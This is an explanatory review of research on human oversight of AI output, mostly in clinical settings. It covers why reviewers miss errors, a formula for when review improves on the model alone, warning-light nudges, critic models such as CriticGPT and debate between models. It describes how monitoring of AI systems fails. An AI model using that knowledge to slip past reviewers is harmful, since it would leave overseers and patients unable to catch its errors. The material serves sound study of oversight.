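Perrett and colleagues' results suggest what a reviewer should look at, although they didn't test reviewers. Someone who only read the code might well miss a wrong weight, but anyone who glanced at an estimate in the billions would know immediately that the script was broken. Estimates that are wrong but believable are harder to catch. The researchers could identify these because they knew the true effects in the simulated data. An analyst with real data doesn't know the true effects, and would have to find the mistake in the method or repeat the analysis another way.

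### Why reviewers miss errors

In Zhou and colleagues' counts, physicians caught a larger share of the errors that were easy to recognize. Among the errors of all kinds that transcriptionists left behind, physicians eliminated 61% of the nonsense phrases, but only 24% of the missing words and 18% of the extra ones. The 61% figure is rough because only 31 nonsense phrases reached the physicians. The pattern is still to be expected, since readers tend to notice nonsense, while a sentence with a stray "no" in it can be grammatical and mean the opposite of what the physician said. In one note, the words "as needed" disappeared from an instruction for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored them.

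Language models seldom produce nonsense, the easiest kind of error for reviewers to see. O'Kane and colleagues worry that a fluent note with a serious mistake may get less scrutiny than a rough draft.

Omissions are harder still to notice. Rates reported in the studies of AI-written notes that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed suggest that models invented material in 1.5% of note sentences and left out relevant material from 3.5% of transcript sentences. Inventions were more often serious, in that 44% could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of omissions. Multiplying these figures gives serious inventions in about 0.7% of note sentences and serious omissions from about 0.6% of transcript sentences. Since a transcript usually has many more sentences than the note made from it, serious omissions probably outnumber serious inventions.

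Whether an error is visible doesn't fully explain whether reviewers catch it. At least 13 of the 20 physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed the misspelled drug name on the screen.

One possible reason is that most of the drafts were fine. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) explains that people monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails, an effect called vigilance decrement. Biro's team suspect that it affected their physicians, even though 22% of the drafts were faulty. Errors may be much rarer in practice. If one draft in a hundred were faulty, a clinician who reads 20 a day would see about one bad draft in a working week. If rarity does reduce attention, experiments that plant many errors overstate the share of errors people catch in ordinary use. None of these experiments varied the error rate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

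Patients can be better off overall even when clinicians become less vigilant, if the model improves enough. Suppose a model gets 20 drafts in 100 wrong and clinicians fix a third of them, so about 13 wrong replies go out. A better model gets 2 in 100 wrong, and clinicians relax and fix only a tenth of them, so fewer than 2 wrong replies go out. Patients are much safer, but almost entirely because of the model. The number of errors clinicians prevent has fallen from about 7 per 100 drafts to 0.2.

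Reviewers also stop searching when an answer seems good enough. AHRQ calls one version of this functional fixedness, in which a plausible diagnosis makes people less likely to consider rarer ones. A vomiting child usually has a stomach bug, so a draft that says so sounds right. Confirmation bias has a similar effect, because clinicians see little reason to examine a draft that matches what they already suspected. This weakens the advice to form an opinion before opening the draft. An independent opinion helps when it differs from the draft, but if both contain the same mistake, their agreement makes the mistake look more credible.

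Time pressure makes people rely more on automation, according to AHRQ, and clinics usually buy the software because they are short of time. In simulations cited by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-written consultation note. A manager who expects the software to save time may not allow for this editing. But more time doesn't guarantee a good check. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had more than 12 minutes per case, and bad advice still misled them.

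How the time helps depends on what the check involves. Sánchez argues that a reader can verify a mark on a scan with little effort by inspecting the marked spot, whereas verifying a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A reviewer who can't diagnose the patient unaided then has little basis for rejecting the model's answer. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits a finding cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It would also help explain why transcriptionists did so well, since they could check a doubtful word by replaying the recording.

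Knowing where to look can make a hard check easy. In Gaube and colleagues' X-rays, wrong advice did a lot of damage in two cases that required physicians to look behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs, where doctors often miss disease. Physicians who know to check these areas can test the advice in seconds. Without that knowledge, they may study the rest of the image carefully and find nothing that contradicts the advice.

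## When does a human check improve on the model alone?

Reviewers sometimes change correct answers to wrong ones, so whether a check helps depends on the model as well as the reviewer. A person who improves a mediocre model's output may make a better model's output worse.

### The net effect of review

Call the model's accuracy *a*, the catch rate *c* and the false override rate *f*. A share 1 − *a* of the outputs is wrong, and the reviewer fixes a share *c* of those. A share *a* is right, and the reviewer spoils a share *f* of those. Subtracting the losses from the gains gives:

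change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*

If a clinician fixes 40% of a model's wrong drafts and introduces errors into 3% of its correct ones, the value of review depends on the model's accuracy. With a model that is right 80% of the time, review would change accuracy by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.056, a gain of 5.6 percentage points. If the clinic switched to a model that is right 95% of the time and the clinician's rates stayed the same, the change would be 0.05 × 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.03 = −0.0085, a loss of 0.85 percentage points.

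| Model's accuracy | Wrong drafts fixed, per 1,000 | Correct drafts spoiled, per 1,000 | Change in accuracy | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 24 | +5.6 points | 10% |
| 95% | 20 | 28.5 | −0.85 points | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 29.7 | −2.6 points | 0.4% |

The better model leaves the clinician fewer errors to fix and more correct drafts to change wrongly. Review breaks even when the share of correct drafts the clinician wrongly changes equals *c*(1 − *a*) ÷ *a*, where *a* is the model's accuracy and *c* is the share of its errors the clinician corrects. This threshold falls toward zero as accuracy approaches 100%. With this clinician, review stops helping once the model is right more than 93% of the time. Switching to the better model still benefits patients, but they would do slightly better if nobody changed its drafts.

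The clinician could respond by changing fewer drafts, but that helps only if the changes they give up are mostly bad ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a related result for yes-or-no decisions. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and nobody overturns an answer they agree on, the combination is more accurate than either of them only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI. A clinic could run a similar test without knowing its model's accuracy. It could ask an expert to compare the two versions of a sample of changed drafts, without saying which is which, and then count whether the changes fixed more drafts than they spoiled.

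### How often do people reject correct answers?

The 3% in the example is an assumption, and measured rates are often higher. Campagner and colleagues collected seven studies in which doctors diagnosed a case, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. None used a language model, but their published counts are detailed enough to calculate each term in the formula.

| What the doctors judged | AI's accuracy | Catch rate | False override rate | Change from AI alone |
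|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 83% | 49% | 16% | −5.6 points |
| Heart traces | 70% | 29% | 17% | −3.6 points |
| Knee scans | 80% | 66% | 20% | −3.0 points |
| Small-bowel lesions | 81% | 39% | 10% | −0.5 points |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 63% | 10% | +4.3 points |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 42% | 5% | +7.3 points |
| Spinal fractures | 78% | 86% | 11% | +10.4 points |

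The share of errors that reviewers catch isn't enough to judge whether review is worthwhile, because reviewers can also reject correct answers. The radiologists who read knee scans caught two thirds of the AI's errors but still lowered its accuracy, because they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers. The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions caught only 42% of the errors but raised accuracy by seven points, because they seldom rejected a correct answer.

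In the four studies where review did harm, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Across those studies, doctors kept a wrong answer despite the AI's right one 1,339 times and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 169 times. The harm therefore seems to have come more from doctors sticking to their own wrong answers than from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues suggest, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. However, five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so the errors may not resemble those of a real product.

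Rejecting correct answers lowers accuracy most when the model is very accurate. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection experiment in which people who saw the judgements of a model with about 90% accuracy were right 76% of the time. They must have rejected at least around 15% of the model's correct judgements, and more if they caught any of its errors.

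### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

Human–AI synergy means that a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. This is a harder test than whether AI helps people, and many studies never apply it. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation.

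Combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended on which partner was stronger. When people were stronger, the combination beat both partners (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review shows why the person's own skill matters. Similar participants used the same interface with an AI that was right 73% of the time, first to spot fake hotel reviews and then to identify birds.

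| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Since the AI was equally accurate at both tasks, only the catch rate and the false override rate can explain the difference. People must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's mistakes about birds to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI.

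The kind of task also mattered. Combining people with AI reduced performance when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to improve it when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 comparisons involved creation, so the gain could not be distinguished from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation lets each partner do a different part of the work, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer.

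*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a more recent study of texts about end-of-life care, fits this pattern. Thirty healthcare professionals judged how medically sound the texts were. An estimated 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised scored 4 or higher, compared with 65% of the texts physicians wrote alone and 53% of the unrevised AI drafts. The professionals scored the texts as they read them, with no planted errors, so the ratings could miss mistakes that reviewers overlook.

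The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' review end in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT appeared, so most of them tested older kinds of AI. Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 it included 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

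The second figure rests on just 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That is a reason to doubt that re-checking everything is the best use of a person's time, although the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too.

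### Did the experiments let people learn?

Someone who checks a model's answers for months might learn where it fails, but most experiments give people no chance to. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. Only ten of the 74 told participants the correct answers, and none varied this to measure the effect.

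Berger and colleagues then compared the studies that gave such feedback with those that didn't, and found the largest difference where the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when people got feedback (*g* = 0.30) and negative synergy when they didn't (*g* = −0.31). This is plausible, since an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out when the AI was wrong.

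The evidence that explanations with feedback help is weak. The estimate, from 24 comparisons in at most ten papers, has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be slightly harmful. The evidence that explanations without feedback do harm is stronger, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. Both findings are correlational, and researchers who give feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

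Learning might also help people match the AI's performance without exceeding it. In three studies with detailed enough records, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely, provided they had useful cues about when it was right. This would lead them to override fewer correct answers, but to do better than the AI alone, they would also need to keep catching its errors.

### What happened when physicians used language models

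At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), they report a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After statistical adjustment, its score was 16 points higher than that of the physicians who worked without it (confidence interval 2 to 30 points).

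This trial didn't test review in the usual sense, although people often cite it as proof that doctors make a good model's results worse. The physicians never saw the GPT-4 answers that scored 92%. The researchers had produced those answers with a carefully refined prompt, while the physicians had to work out for themselves what to ask. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how the physicians used the chatbot rather than how they judged its answers.

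In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this explanation with 70 physicians and the same cases. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's and point out any disagreements. Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, against 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different from either group's average. The better workflow thus closed most of the gap between physicians and the AI, but the physicians still didn't measurably improve on the AI alone.

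Kidney specialists and other doctors gained even more from GPT-5 but still scored further below the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants listed up to three possible diagnoses for difficult kidney cases. Their lists included the right diagnosis 37% of the time without AI and 58% with it, while GPT-5 alone reached 77%.

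Participants in the AI group answered before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, so the researchers could see what accounted for the remaining 20 points. In 178 instances the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and participants corrected only 85 of these. Wrong suggestions led participants to change only one of their 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one. GPT-5 was probably right on many of those 69 cases, so this is weak evidence of how well doctors resist bad advice. The results do suggest that the larger problem in this trial was participants rejecting good advice.

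Primary care doctors also improved with an AI assistant in a trial with spoken consultations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 doctors interviewed 260 simulated patients and listed the right diagnosis 62% of the time alone and 75% with the assistant. Because the trial compared doctors with and without the assistant, it shows that the assistant was useful but doesn't show that the doctors improved on it.

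Reviews of the wider clinical literature reach a similar conclusion. In 2025, Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports their finding that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked only at language models and found that clinicians working with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

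In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), however, people who worked with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they improved on their own unaided scores even on questions the model couldn't solve by itself. They worked out answers in conversation with the model, which let them contribute more than they could by only approving or rejecting its answers. The result is a good reason not to assume that the average shortfall always applies, but it offers less support for having someone sign off on finished answers.

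### What average accuracy leaves out

In a JAMA essay from August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, putting humans in or on the loop to correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports their comparison with chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017, and notes that two of the co-authors have financial interests in medical AI.

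John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objected in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that nobody with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. That is a claim about what patients want, not about accuracy. A better objection is that the essay's conclusion holds only for what the studies measured. Every win in chess counts the same, but medical errors differ enormously in how much harm they do.

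The formula counts every error equally. In the example with the 95% accurate model, the clinician fixed 20 drafts in 1,000 and spoiled 28.5. Review would still reduce harm overall if the errors fixed were, on average, more than 1.4 times as harmful as those introduced. A clinician who catches missed heart attacks and occasionally adds some outdated diet advice would easily exceed that ratio. But reviewers may not catch the worst errors. Missed escalations of care were slightly more common in the drafts that Stanford clinicians used than in those they discarded.

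Small trials can also miss rare, severe errors. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases, a trial with 250 cases has a 78% chance of containing no example. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a test in which five leading models read the same brain scan. One of them mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. One scan can't show how often this happens, but in an average score the error would count the same as a slightly imprecise diagnosis.

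Whether a human check improves on the model can depend on the measure used. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested experts who used AI to mark brief arousals in recordings. They typically did no better than the AI at marking individual events. But when they used the AI for quality control, they often beat it on total counts, which matter more to clinicians.

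Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the person and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and a reviewer working alone would be wrong in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer would be right in about eight of the ten cases the model gets wrong, and so could catch those errors. If the reviewer finds the same cases hard, they might be right in only two of the ten, even though both accuracy scores are unchanged.

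Doctors and AI seem to find many of the same cases hard. In the colorectal study, which used a real AI tool, endoscopists' first answers were wrong in 23% of all cases but in 48% of the cases the AI got wrong. Cusacovich and colleagues ran their assistant in the background even when physicians couldn't see it. In consultations where its leading suggestion was wrong, 39% of the unaided physicians' first diagnoses matched that suggestion. Among physicians who could see the suggestion, the figure was 56%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

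People can fail to correct a model's mistakes when it has low confidence, which is a problem for the popular idea of sending them only those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers, they adopted its suggestion in 61% of the cases where it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 29% of the time.

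The order of work can also make two opinions less independent than they look. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case by itself, but its input included the physician's answers when the physician went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

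Some decisions have no single correct answer, so accuracy can't determine who should make them. A model might correctly predict that an operation would give a frail patient a few more months, most of them in hospital. Whether that is worth it depends on what the patient wants from the time they have left. A clinician can help the patient decide, but the clinician's own preferences have no more authority than the model's recommendation. The case for human involvement is therefore strongest for the patient and doesn't necessarily extend to whoever reviews the model's output.

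Accountability is a separate reason to keep a person involved. Sánchez points out that an identifiable, licensed clinician is responsible for a diagnosis made without AI, whereas AI spreads responsibility among developers, the organisations that deploy it and its users. A harmed patient needs someone who can explain the decision and put things right. But a clinician can be responsible for an answer without changing it, and naming one doesn't improve accuracy if they lack the time or knowledge to judge the answer. Researchers have seldom tested whether accountability makes care safer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that papers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely measured either.

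## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

Reviewers seem to catch more errors when they are told which answers may be wrong or given evidence to check answers against. Asking them to think harder has worked less well. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that clinicians' watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard and that hospitals should design the work to support it. Two 2026 trials of such designs had different results.

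### A warning light for doubtful advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each case.

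The researchers set the light by having Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the advice, then averaging the ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 80% and 50% would average 75% and turn the light red.

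Physicians who saw the light and the accuracy figure scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores on the three cases with faulty advice by about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, faulty advice in half the cases lowered average scores by 14 points, so the cues might recover about half that loss.

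The trial can't show which cue helped, because everyone in the group saw both. The accuracy figure probably did little by itself, since it described ChatGPT's usual performance and half of the advice in the trial was wrong. Unlike the figure, the light differed from case to case.

The trial may also overstate how well the light works. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so even GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. When ChatGPT itself makes a mistake, the same model may well rate the wrong answer highly, and the other two models may make the same mistake. The light could then turn green beside a wrong diagnosis, and physicians might trust that diagnosis more than they would have without a light.

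### Answering before the AI does

The other trial tested the popular advice that people should form their own view before they see the AI's answer. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes them as physicians, although 38% were final-year medical students. The AI was not a language model, and the researchers edited its answers to control how often it was right. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

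Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first didn't help overall, and in the last block those who did so got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

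The gap in that last comparison is about one recording per person, since each person judged ten recordings per block. The scores varied widely, so a 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly −2 to 27 points. The trial gives good reason to doubt that answering first protects people from a failing AI, but only weak reason to think it does harm.

The people who answered first often gave up a correct answer. As the AI got worse, their initial answers stayed about as accurate, but their final answers deteriorated. They also lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

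Changing their answers was more reasonable than it looks, because the researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree:

chance that the AI is right when they disagree = (0.96 × 0.2) ÷ (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) = 86%

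A physician who believed the 96% figure should usually have switched to the AI's answer when the two disagreed. But if the AI's true accuracy was 50%, it would be right in only 20% of disagreements, so switching would usually be a mistake. Answering first shows a physician that they disagree with the AI, but not which of them is wrong.

### Is information what makes the difference?

The warning light showed physicians which advice was likely to be wrong, whereas answering first only required more effort. That would explain why only the warning light helped. This explanation also fits the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians who gave their own diagnoses first did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first.

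Answering first shows how often a reviewer disagrees with the AI, but only if somebody counts the disagreements. In the example above, a physician would disagree with a 96% accurate AI about two times in ten. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they would disagree eight times in ten. Someone concentrating on one recording after another can miss that change, but software that counted disagreements would show it immediately. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers watch for malfunctions, because they can monitor many more cases than one physician sees.

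Other evidence suggests that order does matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians did too, especially when the recommendation came with a language model's explanation. With the heart sounds, the same effect should have done the most damage when the AI was always wrong, yet people who saw that AI's answer first did no worse. This might be because the heart-sound AI gave no explanations.

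The two trials also differ in too many ways to settle the question. A physician can reread a written case and compare it with the advice, but a heart sound offers less to check. The heart-sound participants also had a reassuring but badly outdated accuracy figure, and nothing they saw contradicted it. A better test would give one group real warning lights and another group random ones. If the random lights helped just as much, the benefit would come from extra effort.

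### Explanations, sources and stated confidence

A model's explanation might expose a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats of advice from GPT-4 with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans, either alone or with advice in one of the formats.

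| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

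The lists of diagnoses did worst at preventing errors, even though doctors learn to consider several. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and discourage a reader from thinking of a sixth.

The researchers also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the lists. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it came with full reasoning as when it came with almost none. The reasoning group received more accurate advice and was somewhat more willing to follow it when it was right. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning group lost its lead, scoring 94% against 96% with lists and 90% with single diagnoses. That comparison leaves out many cases where the advice might have mattered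 most, but it casts doubt on the claim about error detection. The 30% figure also comes from just four cases, since GPT-4 got the other 16 right.

Showing evidence without a verdict has worked better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check factual claims in responses from the chatbot Gemini. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers tested ten ways of showing this material to people, who checked the sentences on which the AI was least confident.

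Verdicts, explanations and confidence scores made people too ready to agree with the AI. Seeing only search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was 87.7% accurate. Combining its verdicts with the judgements of unaided people raised accuracy to 89.3%, and combining them with the judgements of people who saw only the evidence raised it to 91.3%. The evidence added only two points overall because people checked just 280 of the sentences, where it added nearly 14 points.

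As the raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. A company that tests a review tool on new staff may therefore need to test it again after a few months.

Reviewers also need the evidence put in front of them. Zheng and colleagues' participants opened the sources for fewer than half of the recommendations, whereas Jain and colleagues showed the quotations on the screen. But doing more research doesn't always help reviewers. In an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025), people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong, possibly because of confirmation bias.

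Stated confidence made people over-rely on the AI in the fact-checking study but seemed to help in the trial with the warning light. The source of the confidence may explain the difference. Jain and colleagues' AI answered each question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those answers that agreed, so a mistake it made every time would get 100% confidence. The warning light relied partly on other models, which might not make the same mistake. Wording could also matter, as Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that people respond better to doubt expressed in words than in numbers.

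### Models that write critiques

A second model can also point out errors in an output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's best-known example, CriticGPT, which was trained to review code. Experienced contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. Several models then critiqued the altered code. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could judge which critiques had found them. The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model and then the critic, much as in ordinary RLHF.

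A critic can raise its catch rate by complaining about everything, so McAleese and colleagues needed a way to control how much it complained. They generated many critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + (length setting × number of passages criticised)

A higher setting produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more quibbles and invented bugs.

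CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without it, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each program. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone. These human-model teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but rarely added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

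False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and a critic flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A clinician who finds that about two thirds of the alarms are false may start to ignore them, or may change drafts that were correct.

Later results suggest that not every model makes a good critic. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review the work. In a new session without the original conversation, it found 27% of the errors, and fewer than a third of its comments matched a planted error. Some of the other comments may have described real faults that Song didn't plant, and the automatic matching may have missed some correct ones. A second review in the original session did worse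 than a review in a new session. It is unclear whether a single review in a new session beats a single review in the original one, because that advantage disappeared when Song averaged repeated runs and dropped one run with unreliable records.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) found that two models reviewing scientific manuscripts caught more errors when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. The test used 165 submissions to a machine-learning conference, with 145 errors inserted into 55 of them. For example, one abstract gave a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results gave 2.25. The models caught 12% of the errors without the instruction and 22% with it.

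The models also marked weak papers generously, giving the clear rejections at least 7 out of 10, while people had given them an average of 3.4. When the models received only a manuscript's text, half of their reviews still described its figures. Both models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are older open-weight systems, so current leading models may do much better. No human reviewers looked for the same 145 errors, so the audit can't show that they would have caught more.

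In Alharbi's results, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the contradictory numbers when given only text, while Qwen caught 1%, so a reviewer who used only Qwen would catch many more of them by adding Pixtral. But neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. Two models from different developers can miss the same errors, and a reviewer may check less carefully when both report no errors.

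The problem is probably worse when a model checks its own work. Song cites a study in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when the text seemed to come from someone else. The average failure rate was 64.5%. A new session may remove some of this bias, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

Reading the same AI critique can also make human reviewers less independent of each other. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small test in which four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper are weak evidence, but a hospital that gave two doctors the same critique couldn't treat their agreement as two separate opinions.

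A tool can help reviewers without giving them a verdict. *ExCritique* (2026) presents an interactive display for inspecting AI-written explanations alongside automatic measures of their quality. In a short timed task, people found more problematic explanations with this display than with a simpler tool.

### Two models argue before a judge

A single critic might mislead the reviewer, so some researchers have two models argue for opposite answers while a person judges, a method known as AI safety via debate. They hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. A judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

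Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false, both with access to sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. When a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate especially helped judges keep correct answers. Judges with mainstream views changed from right to wrong in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with one adviser.

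The comparison was hard on the single adviser, though, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer about half of the time. Their detailed results show that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same for an adviser that is right with probability *p*:

accuracy with one adviser = *p* × 84% + (1 − *p*) × 37%

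This exceeds the 70.1% from debate once the adviser is right more than about 70% of the time. Many models are right more often than that on ordinary questions. People would probably also trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right, which would make them more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

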